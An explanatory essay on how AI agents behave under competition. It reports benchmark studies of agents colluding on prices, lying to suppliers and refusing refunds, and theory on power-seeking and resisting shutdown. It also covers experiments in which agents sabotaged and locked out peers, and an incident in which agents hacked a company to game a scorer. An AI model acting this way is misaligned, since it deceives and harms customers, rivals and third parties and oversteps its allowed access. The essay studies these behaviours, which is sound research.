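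Inc. Russia reports that the first cartel began when Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 wholesale, for less than $2.15 a bottle. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it charged $2.14 too. Sol then complained to the simulated management, demanding that it intervene, fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement, though Sol had broken it first. The management answered every complaint with the same automatic message and took no action.

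| Model | Final Arena balance | Agreements broken | Refunds paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 | $655 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 | $8.54 |
| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 | not reported |

The balances come from TechFeed, and the other figures are the ones that TechRepublic reports from Andon Labs.

Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six games. It tried to divide the products among the sellers and agree on minimum prices, while planning to undercut its partners on the most profitable items. It also became a wholesaler, offering rivals discounts if they charged the retail prices it specified and threatening a price war if they refused. At one point it noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed similar arrangements.

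The count of 11 broken agreements depends on both how many agreements Opus 5 made and how often it broke them, so it doesn't measure how likely Opus 5 was to keep a particular promise.

None of this requires a negative w, because each behavior can be profitable. Threatening a price war can make money if the rival gives in, cheating on a cartel brings in customers, and ignoring refunds saves money. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could keep both the money and the tokens (the units of text it would use to reply) because it saw no clear penalty. It gained very little by refusing refunds. If Sol's $655 covers the same six games, refunds cost Sol about $109 a game, or 1.5% of its final balance, and Sol still came first.

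### A misplaced record

The leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists Opus 5 with a balance of $11,181.87, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes that benchmark as a single agent running its own business, with no rival agents to collude with. Several reports of the July results mistakenly present the figure, rounded to $11,182, as a record balance from the competition. They include Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and TechRepublic, which attributes it to "competitive vending machine operation".

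The mistake changes the apparent lesson. If $11,182 were the Arena result, the model that colluded and cheated most would have beaten everyone. In the Arena, it finished about $400 behind a model that broke two agreements and paid its refunds. Six games can't show that honesty pays, of course, but they give no support to the idea that Opus 5 won by cheating its rivals. (GPT-6 Astra has since taken the single-agent record with about $15,515.)

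The results could be consistent with Anthropic's claim, made a few days earlier and relayed by TechFeed, that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, although the two seem to conflict. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with other Claude models, while the July round compared it with models from two other developers. A model can also have a low rate of deception across many kinds of task but deceive often in one kind, such as bargaining for profit with nobody in charge. And some of the worst conduct in July, such as ignoring a valid refund claim, involved no false statement, so a test of honesty could miss it. Anthropic's claim therefore doesn't show that a model with a good honesty score will deal fairly in a market.

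### From cartels to invented quotes

By September, the newest models had stopped colluding. Andon Labs ran four Arena games with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and none joined a cartel. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. Such changes from one release to the next seem common. In a round described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price-fixing.

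All three September models lied to their suppliers, though. In a single-agent run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. The supplier refused. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

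GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four Arena games, was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. It also refused most customer refunds, and Opus 5.5 refused refunds too.

These examples are better evidence of intent than the false claims in the emails, because Andon Labs counts a statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in the text it was working from, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. However, they are selected examples, with no overall rate like the one Li and colleagues calculated.

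The change between July and September suggests that a model can learn to avoid one kind of misconduct without treating others better in general. Price-fixing is well known and illegal, but inventing a quote looks much more like ordinary haggling, and a model that refuses to collude can still do it.

### When cooperation harms the customers

The July cartel was an attempt at collusion. An invented example with the same prices shows how much customers pay when colluding sellers keep to their agreement.

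Suppose three sellers each run a vending machine. Water costs them $1.50 a bottle, and competition has pushed the price down to $1.60. They sell 300 bottles a week between them, so each makes $10. They then agree to charge $2.15. Sixty customers stop buying, and each seller now sells 80 bottles at a profit of $0.65, making $52. Together the sellers gain $126, but the 240 remaining customers pay $132 more, and the other 60 go without water they would have bought at the old price. The cartel is unfair to customers and also mildly harmful overall, because they lose more than the sellers gain.

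If one seller charges $2.14, it takes all 240 customers and makes about $154 that week instead of $52. If the others respond by going back to $1.60 permanently, cheating pays only for a seller whose weekly discount factor is below about 0.71. But if they merely match the new price, as Opus 5 did in July, the cheating seller keeps its one-week gain and loses less than a dollar a week afterwards, which gives sellers an incentive to cheat.

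Giving the sellers a stake in each other's profits would strengthen the cartel. If each one maximised the combined profit of all three, none would undercut even once, because doing so would lower that profit from the $156 they make at $2.15 to $154. As with the low bids described earlier, the agents gain at the expense of people whose payoffs are not part of their objective.

### Pricing algorithms before and after language models

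Software learned to collude on prices before language models ran shops. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied agents that used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. Li and colleagues cite the paper on tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. They cite *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, for the same behaviour in language models that could see each other's prices.

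In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues found that collusion on prices weakens when the agents differ from one another, as they typically do in real deployments. One possible reason is that a cartel fails if a single member undercuts it, and different models are less likely to all make the same choice. If four different models each have an 80% chance of keeping to the agreed price, independently of the others, all four keep to it only 41% of the time, compared with 80% for four copies of one model that always make the same choice. Differences in costs or patience could have a similar effect, since a price that suits one seller may give another a reason to undercut it.

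The July round fits this pattern fairly well. Three different models kept forming agreements, and kept breaking them.

Anthropic found much smoother collusion in a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete on price for the same buyers. The game had between three and eight agents, each with a wholesale cost of 10 and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost at once. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

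The speed is striking, especially for the larger groups. When n sellers share the market equally, the earlier threshold of 0.5 for d becomes (n − 1)/n, because a seller who undercuts the others takes all their customers. That gives about 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. Agents that count all rounds nearly equally could meet either threshold, but they would still need to find the high price and trust the others to keep to it. Anthropic's explanation is that similar agents tend to act alike, which removes the natural pressure to compete.

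Anthropic then took away every direct means of communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Matching alone doesn't establish collusion, since fierce competitors also end up charging the same price, just above 10. A shared price that stays well above cost would indicate collusion, but Anthropic calls the outcome collusion without giving the price. If that description is right, regulators would have to examine prices as well as agents' emails to catch cartels, because agents can form one using only public prices. Banning public prices would be a poor solution, since customers need them too.

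### Does a simulation tell us about real trade?

Inc. Russia reports that the models in the July round knew they were in a simulation, and the researchers acknowledge this. An agent that knows this could treat lying to a supplier like bluffing in poker, since nobody loses real money and only profit counts toward the score. If so, Vending-Bench measures how well models play a ruthless business game, and its results are little evidence of how they would run a real shop.

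Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder and one of the researchers behind the email study, doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss the results. He argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models do. He has a point, because a model that mistook a real shop for another test would behave as it did in the game. That means the behaviour could carry over to real trade, but it is no reason to expect the same rates there.

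The bias could also run the other way, because a model that suspects it is being watched may behave better than it would unobserved. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge quoted by Futurism, says models used to be confused about what they were and now have "a pretty good grasp on their situation". If so, both problems will get harder to rule out. Opus 5 joined cartels in every game and Opus 5.5 in none, so the artificial setting can't by itself explain why models collude. But Opus 5.5 may only have become better at recognising a test of its conduct.

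The simulation may differ from real business more in enforcement than in awareness. In the simulation, the management ignored complaints and no court could punish a cartel. A real shop that never pays refunds can lose its customers or its payment provider, and the threat of these losses could make even a self-interested agent behave better. This argument is strongest for refunds and open price-fixing. It is weaker for invented quotes, because a real supplier usually can't check what a competitor charged either, so I think lying to suppliers is the result most likely to carry over to real business.

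So far, real deployments offer little evidence of ruthlessness. In December 2025, Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal put one Claude agent in charge of a vending kiosk in the newspaper's offices, with a second agent acting as chief executive. Futurism reports that the kiosk began with $1,000 and that purchases including a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish ruined it. The kiosk failed to look after its own interests, and newer models are much better at business, so we can learn little from this case about how they would treat a rival.

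In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents devise their own businesses and compete for profit in the real world. Two of the ventures it lists are Same Day Funeral Programs, which had made two sales and lost $503, and Santa Picked Up, which had made four sales and lost $177. Businesses this small have few customers and little market power, so they are a weak test of how agents treat customers and rivals. A better test would give the same agents the same suppliers and rivals, truthfully tell half of them that the trade is real, and compare how often each group lies.

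## Can an agent without a selfish goal still behave selfishly?

The vending agents had their own profits to protect. Most AI agents are instead given a task, such as fixing a program or booking a trip, and gain nothing by finishing it. They can still treat others much as a selfish agent would, because other agents and people can get in the way of almost any task.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that whatever a system is trying to achieve, it is more likely to succeed if it has plenty of resources, keeps running and keeps its goal. He therefore expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to acquire resources, protect themselves from harm and guard their goals against modification, even when those goals are harmless. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

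### A worked example

Suppose agent A has to convert a hospital's old records by morning and shares a machine with two other agents that have their own tasks. If all three run at once, each finishes with probability 0.3. If A stops the other two, it finishes with probability 0.9. For a task worth V, stopping them raises the expected value from 0.3V to 0.9V. This is an improvement for any positive V, whether A is converting hospital records, planning vaccine deliveries or writing advertisements. In the formula used earlier, A's payoff p is 1 if it finishes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and w is 0.

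An operator's pause at midnight would also lower A's chance of finishing, just as a rival job does, so an objective that counts only the finished records favours preventing the pause.

A might also ask the other two to wait. Suppose they agree 95% of the time, and otherwise all three carry on as before. A then finishes with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87. Suppose also that the other two still finish one task between them on average.

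| A's choice | A's chance of finishing | Tasks the others finish, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them running | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Ask them to wait | 0.87 | 1 |
| Stop them | 0.9 | 0 |

If A values only its own task, it still stops the others to gain an extra 0.03. Any w above 0.03 is enough to make it ask instead. If A couldn't ask, w would have to be above 1 before it left the others running. So a little concern for others changes A's behaviour much more when A has a considerate option that works nearly as well.

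The same is true of penalties. Suppose an administrator ends A's run with probability q whenever A stops the others. If A's only alternative is to leave them running, it still stops them unless q is above 2/3, but if it can also ask, a q of 4% is enough to deter it.

### What the theorem about power proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of Omohundro's argument. It studies Markov decision processes, which model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each one. A policy is optimal for a given reward function if no other policy can beat it. The paper defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best reward the agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. For example, if each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power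 of 1/2. If the agent can instead choose to stay where it is or move permanently to a second state, its power is 2/3, because the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3.

A small example shows why optimal agents tend to prefer power. An agent can let itself be switched off, or it can stay on and later settle in any one of three other states. There are 24 ways to rank these four final states by reward. Being switched off comes first in 6 of them, so an agent that cares only about its final state does best by staying on in the other 18, or three-quarters of the rankings.

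Turner and colleagues proved that certain symmetries in an agent's environment make it optimal to seek power under most reward functions, and that these symmetries exist in many environments where the agent can be shut down. The proof doesn't assume the agent has any instincts, which answers critics who say that worries about power-seeking only project human instincts onto machines.

But the theorem doesn't settle what trained systems do, because it is a count of reward functions, and developers don't choose theirs at random. A developer who rewards an agent for switching off when asked has picked one of the 6 rankings in which switching off is the best choice. The result also depends on how much the agent values later states. If the agent in the example cares only about its next state, and rewards are random, being switched off is the better choice half the time.

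The theorem also covers a single agent, for which everyone else is part of the environment. Keeping options open might mean taking machines from others, but it might also mean saving money or making backups, which hurts nobody. Training may also produce a policy that is far from optimal. Turner and colleagues relax the assumption of optimality in an appendix, but they leave learned, real-world policies to future work.

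MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan, Chan and colleagues published in 2023, was an early experiment with trained agents. It uses 134 text adventure games, with labels for choices that harm others, break ethical rules or gain power. Agents trained only to earn points behaved less morally and sought more power than agents that chose at random, though fairly simple methods could make them less harmful. The games' writers decided which choices earn points, so the results partly reflect what makes a good adventure story, and the agents were primitive by current standards. The experiment is still historically useful because its agents learned to do harm from a score that didn't reward harm as such.

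### Three agents and one program

The conflicting-instructions experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026 comes much closer to the worked example. Each episode used three copies of one Claude model. Anthropic told each copy to translate the same Python program into another programming language, but gave each a different target language. At first, none knew that the others existed. They worked for four hours, each from its own machine, on the program, which ran on a fourth machine. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the design.

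Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents then sabotaged each other's work while protecting their own, and some disguised their interference or made it look like another agent's doing. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- In an ending by force, one agent shut the others out of the program.
- In an ending by passivity, all but one agent gave up and refused to take part any further.
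- In a truce, all three agreed to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way.
- The remaining episodes never settled.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 out of 120. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. When runs with Opus 4.8 or either of the two Mythos models settled, they usually did so within two hours.

The 98% describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this, and a truce followed. Anthropic concludes that skill at making peace doesn't simply increase with other capabilities, and that more capable models can use force sooner. If an agent wins within minutes and makes peace an hour later, it may already have done lasting damage to a system that customers depend on.

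In many of the successful runs, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They left written apologies, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly". A Mythos Preview agent considered locking the other two out but noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", though it also asked whether an endless fight would be worse. Such remarks suggest these agents gave some weight to the others' interests, at least once they saw them as colleagues.

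Several Mythos 5 episodes ended in a contest, with the agents agreeing to compare how well the program performed in each language and keep the winner. The agent assigned to Rust had proposed a measurable test that it expected Rust to win, and in its reasoning it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping", or picking the measure that suited it best. The other two agents lost and gave up their migrations.

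Drawing lots would have given each of the three agents a one-in-three chance. A performance test gave the Rust agent much better odds and avoided a fight, so it was a good choice for an agent that still valued only its own migration. The outcome was better than sabotage, but the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions under a deal that no human had approved. One of those users might have preferred a slower language that their staff already knew.

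### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

Agents can also obstruct each other without meaning to. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests but accepted only 117 jobs.

Each agent had the same incentive as a fisher on the shared lake. Asking more often improves one agent's chance of getting a slot, but the extra traffic slows everyone down. The agents needed no goal beyond finishing their own jobs to behave this way. Anthropic again blames the similarity of its agents, since a habit that is a minor nuisance in one agent can overwhelm a system when all of them share it. It suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but adds that the forum's success would depend on the agents'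 instructions and the model's willingness to collaborate.

These figures come from one run, and without knowing how many jobs the system could have handled, we can't tell how many were lost.

### Why did the agents fight?

One explanation is that the agents read their instructions too literally. Somebody who asks for a program to be moved to Rust presumably wants a working program, but not if getting it takes a night of sabotage. Anthropic makes the same point with the request "buy me new shoes", which carries unstated limits on size and price. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls this overeagerness in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Anderson expects that as reinforcement learning becomes more aggressive, increasingly subtle mistakes in instructions could set off surprising conflicts. On this account, the agents misunderstood what their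 principals wanted, and they needed a better understanding of their task more than concern for each other.

A false belief about the other agents is another possible cause. Each agent saw its work disappear and concluded that it was under attack, when another agent was following different instructions. Anthropic says that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals and kept escalating. Once the sabotage began, the belief became partly true, since the other agents really were trying to stop them. This explanation fits the truces well, because the agents often made them after discovering that their instructions conflicted. But their goals still conflicted after that discovery, since the program could end up in only one language, and the Rust agent kept seeking an advantage even after it understood the conflict.

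The agents may also have lacked a good alternative to fighting. In many of the truces, agents asked for human help, but Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether anyone was available to answer. If nobody was, the agents could only fight, give up or make a deal among themselves. They also had enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out, which a careful company might not allow.

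Anthropic could test these explanations separately by telling the agents at the start that their colleagues have different instructions, giving them a human who answers within minutes, or stating that a working program matters more than the language. If sabotage disappeared once someone answered the agents' questions, the original result would be better evidence about missing supervision than about the models. So far, the experiment shows that conflicting tasks are enough to cause sabotage under these conditions, but not which condition matters most.

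### Agents that gave up their own task

Agents don't always put their task ahead of the group. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They used the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

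The agents wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. Some of their experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task, or to end its run early so that the others could learn from the result. Recruiting agents looked for volunteers with little time left, and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent with a very large remaining budget worried that going ahead "forfeits our chance". The others urged it on, and it eventually concluded that the sacrifice was rational.

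Ordinary self-interest explains this poorly, because the information would arrive after the agent's run was over. An agent that expected its run to have ended by then couldn't hope for a favour in return either.

But many of the sacrifices were cheap from the agents' point of view. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing its own task, and an experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by 1 percentage point each. The expected gain to the others is 3 passed tasks, so the agent volunteers if w is above 0.02/3, or less than 0.01. If its own chance were 90%, w would have to be above 0.3. Many of the volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, because they had already seen the answer by illegitimate means, so they thought they had little to lose. (They were wrong. OpenAI ran no such check, and they could have passed by submitting the answer they had.)

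Another agent had planned a risky experiment but cancelled it minutes before submitting. It judged that the others already had good enough evidence and that the risk to its own task was too high. This suggests that at least some agents were weighing risks and benefits, and were not simply eager to sacrifice themselves.

Wijk and colleagues report that they saw no free-riding, and that agents usually shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves. But of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, the investigators classified 97 as motivated by an interest in the scorer and only 21 by a wish to help peers, strengthen the group or return favours. Agents could have several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026)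 points out that this model had itself taken part in the hacking.

The sacrifices plausibly came from training. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that agents learned to defer to other agents in large part because they were trained to work under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to others. A forum post, *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, suggests that OpenAI rewarded groups of agents for their combined score. Suppose five agents each receive the total number of correct answers as their reward. If one agent gives up a guaranteed correct answer and thereby raises each of the other four's chances by 30 percentage points, the expected total rises by 0.2, so training would reinforce the sacrifice. This reward is the common reward from the grid-world experiments, with w = 1 for everyone. An agent trained this way might keep helping its peers in a test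 that scores it alone.

A commenter on the post offers a simpler explanation, that the agents had learned to follow instructions in their environment, including those from other agents. If so, sacrifices should depend more on pressure from recruiters than on the benefit to the group. In the incident, some agents gave in to pressure, while others started experiments on their own initiative. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin also suggests that models are trained to be agreeable and that they learn about solidarity from human writing. These are all hypotheses, and several could be true at once.

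The agents in the two cases had different incentives. Only one of the three migrations could succeed, whereas a trick that fooled the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. This could explain much of the difference in behaviour, even if both sets of agents gave their peers' interests the same weight. The two cases therefore don't show that OpenAI's models are cooperative and Anthropic's are quarrelsome.

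There is some evidence that incentives don't fully explain differences in how agents cooperate. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a game together, they collaborated poorly despite their common goal. Older models left many conflicting changes unmerged, and some newer ones avoided trouble mostly by not touching each other's files.

The cooperation in July also served a harmful end. The agents shared stolen credentials and ways to break into systems, and achieved things none of them could have managed alone. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Anderson notes that others took their peers' participation as a reason to continue. Like the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game, they gave weight to one another and little or none to the people harmed.

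Developers therefore can't solve the problem just by making agents more willing to put the group first. Anderson points out that strong deference to a group makes large-scale collusion more likely, but that agents that hold rigidly to their assigned goals may take extreme action to achieve them. An agent that drops its task for a truce with two colleagues might also drop it to join an attack, unless it can tell which of these actions its principal would accept.

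### What a selfish objective adds

In the hospital example, an agent with nothing to gain for itself had a reason to stop the others. To see what selfishness would add, suppose the administrator gives each of the three agents its own machine, so that each finishes with probability 0.9. A no longer needs to stop anyone, but it could still use the other machines as backups. If machines fail independently, a second raises its chance of finishing from 0.9 to 0.99, and a third raises it to 0.999. An agent that values only finishing the task would take both, as Omohundro's argument implies. But a penalty of 0.01 per machine is enough to stop it at two, because the third adds only 0.009, and once the records are converted it has no use for any of them.

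Suppose A's objective is its own income, and it earns the same amount for each batch of records it converts, with no shortage of customers. Each additional machine is then worth as much to A as the first, and A has no reason to give any back when a job ends. A charge on each machine still works, but it has to match what A can earn with the machine, and A has a lasting reason to get the charge lowered or avoid it.

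If the agents had competitive objectives, giving each its own machine wouldn't end the sabotage, because each would still gain from a rival's failure.

A selfish objective also makes it harder for a principal to end a conflict by giving a new instruction. If a human had told Anthropic's three agents to use Rust, an agent trying to do what its principal wanted would have had no further reason to fight, but an agent rewarded only for completing a migration to Go would still have had one. However, an agent with nothing to gain for itself would also resist the change if it treated the exact wording of its first instruction as its goal.

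## Does competition during training or selection make agents more deceptive?

The agents in the last section came into conflict over tasks people had given them. Competition can also act earlier, when developers decide which behaviour to reinforce and which agents to keep. If misleading sales pitches win slightly more often than honest ones, any process that copies winners will spread misleading pitches, even if nobody asked for them.

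Suppose a developer runs 100 sales agents, each competing with an outside seller for a customer. Honest agents win 50% of the time and misleading ones win 55%. After every round, the developer replaces all 100 with copies of the winners, in proportion to their wins. If ten agents are misleading at the start, they win 5.5 contests on average and the honest ones win 45, so the misleading share rises from 10% to 10.9%. The ratio of misleading to honest agents grows by a factor of 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 every round.

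| Rounds of copying | Share of misleading agents |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 20 | 43% |
| 30 | 66% |
| 50 | 93% |

One round barely changes anything, but the advantage compounds. The same arithmetic would remove misleading agents if they won less often than honest ones.

### Training on the messages that won

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. Each model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, two campaign statements for the same candidate, or two social media posts about the same news story. Twenty readers, simulated by GPT-4o mini with different personas, picked the message they preferred, and the researchers trained the model further on the majority's choice. In one version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. The researchers had instructed the models to stay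 truthful.

The table gives the results for that version. "Gain" is the trained model's win rate against the same model before training, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o judged the content of 1,024 new messages per task.

| Content measured | Qwen: gain | Qwen: share of messages | Llama: gain | Llama: share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
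| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one pitch for a watch case, the trained model praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description didn't mention silicone. The exception was Llama's rate of disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter while the model became more popular.

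The 188.6% increase in disinformation in the paper's abstract is Qwen's, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. That is a serious increase, but most of the others are small in absolute terms. For example, Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to about 27 out of 1,024.

Those few extra misleading pitches can't explain why Llama sold more. Even if every one of them had turned a loss into a win, they would have added only 0.3 points to its win rate, which rose by 5.9. Human buyers also preferred the trained model's pitches, by about 56% to 44%, so the gain in persuasiveness seems real. But most of it must have come from something other than the falsehoods the judge detected. In a small check against human labels, the judge caught eight of ten misleading pitches, and it would have to miss far more than that to change the conclusion.

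El and Zou repeated the training with a second simulated audience, described by age, education and income instead of by biography. The models again won more often, but not every kind of misconduct increased. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose again, by an average of 18% and 19% relative to their starting rates, while election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

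The experiment also lacks an important control, a model trained on messages picked at random. The researchers compared each trained model only with the untrained one, so some of the change might come from training a model on its own writing, regardless of which messages win.

### A market that charged for every word

Deception could also rise as a side effect if the messages readers like tend to contain more unsupported detail. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a similar side effect on accuracy rather than honesty, and it included a control without selection.

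In each market, twenty agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market charged 1 unit per token of output, and another charged nothing for tokens but fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The control had no money, and new agents replaced two randomly chosen ones each round.

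| Market | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Fine for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The first market rewarded short answers rather than wrong ones, but the model usually needs to write out its working to get these problems right. An agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The survivors' prompts came to include lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

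Accuracy tended to rise in the control, so rewording alone can't explain the collapse. The agents also couldn't have decided to cut corners, because they had no memory and the researchers never told them the payment rule or whether their answers were right.

These were wrong answers rather than lies, and they came from one model on a task where the researchers expected brevity to reduce accuracy. But a customer who couldn't check the sums would still have received mostly wrong answers, presented as results. A developer who keeps the cheapest agents could get the same outcome without noticing.

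### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also do the selecting itself by reviewing a contest and changing its approach. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents bid for contracts that neither could fully satisfy. In one example, a clothing brand wants a web shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would accept $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Each bidder must either admit that it misses a requirement or lie about it.

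The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. Its prompt told it to judge trustworthiness by whether a bidder sounded "professional, consistent, and reliable". After one session, the agent reflected on why it had won or lost and rewrote its own instructions once. These are the results when the bidding prompt didn't mention lying:

| Model | Contests won, before → after | Turns with a false claim, before → after |
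| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |

After the rewrite, every model made false claims more often and won more often. But deception was already common before the rewrite, with at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions.

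The exact size of the change is doubtful. The "before" figures come from contests in which each bidder made a single proposal. In those contests, the two bidders' win rates add up to no more than 16%, even though the prompt required the client to name a winner. With only one proposal per session, the share of sessions with a false claim should also equal the share of turns with one, but for Qwen the figures are 88% and 52%.

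Ying and colleagues also steered some agents towards honesty by advising them not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation. These agents could also win; Gemini, for example, won every contest after honesty-guided rewriting. When the researchers tested the rewritten strategies in nine new scenarios, Qwen won 67% with an honesty-guided strategy and 100% with a deception-guided one, while agents that hadn't rewritten their instructions won 11% to 22%.

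The agents in the honesty condition still made false claims in about 40% of their turns, and Gemini and Kimi made more false claims per session than they did without guidance (over five, compared with nearly four). This may be partly because the bidding prompt used in this comparison explicitly allowed misrepresentation, so the agents had conflicting instructions. The warning about reputation was also empty, because the client had no way to detect lies. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of dishonest bidder and doesn't show how a truthful one would have done.

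At least some of the deception was deliberate. In reflections without guidance, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive 80% of the time and Qwen 60%, again with permission to misrepresent. The paper's stronger claim is that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once a whole population uses it, a few newcomers with a different strategy can't spread. This goes beyond the evidence, because one rewrite by one agent doesn't test whether newcomers could spread.

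### Lying without permission

Selection can only spread a behaviour that already occurs, so it matters how often agents make false statements before selection. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which 20 agents built on GPT-5 mini built up industry and armies, attacked their neighbours and drew on a shared biosphere. If the biosphere ran out, everyone lost. Agents could announce whom they would attack next, if anyone.

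The agents' next move contradicted 44% of their announcements when they didn't have permission to lie and 65% when they did. Most of the false announcements were either bluffs, in which the agent threatened an attack and didn't carry it out, or diversions, in which it attacked somebody else. At most about 2% of announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack.

An agent might sincerely announce an attack, then change its mind after seeing that the target has built a larger army, but the researchers would still count the announcement as false. They also had no version of the game without rivalry, so we can't tell from the 44% how much of the behaviour competition caused. Like the vending agents, these agents weren't trained on the contest, but the game suggests that a developer who selected for winners would be choosing among agents that already make many misleading statements.

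### When rivalry between teams rewards cooperation

Competition between teams can also favour agents that treat their teammates well. Suppose each team has three agents, and every pair of teammates plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier.

| Team | Each cooperator's points | Each defector's points | Team total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three cooperators | 6 | – | 18 |
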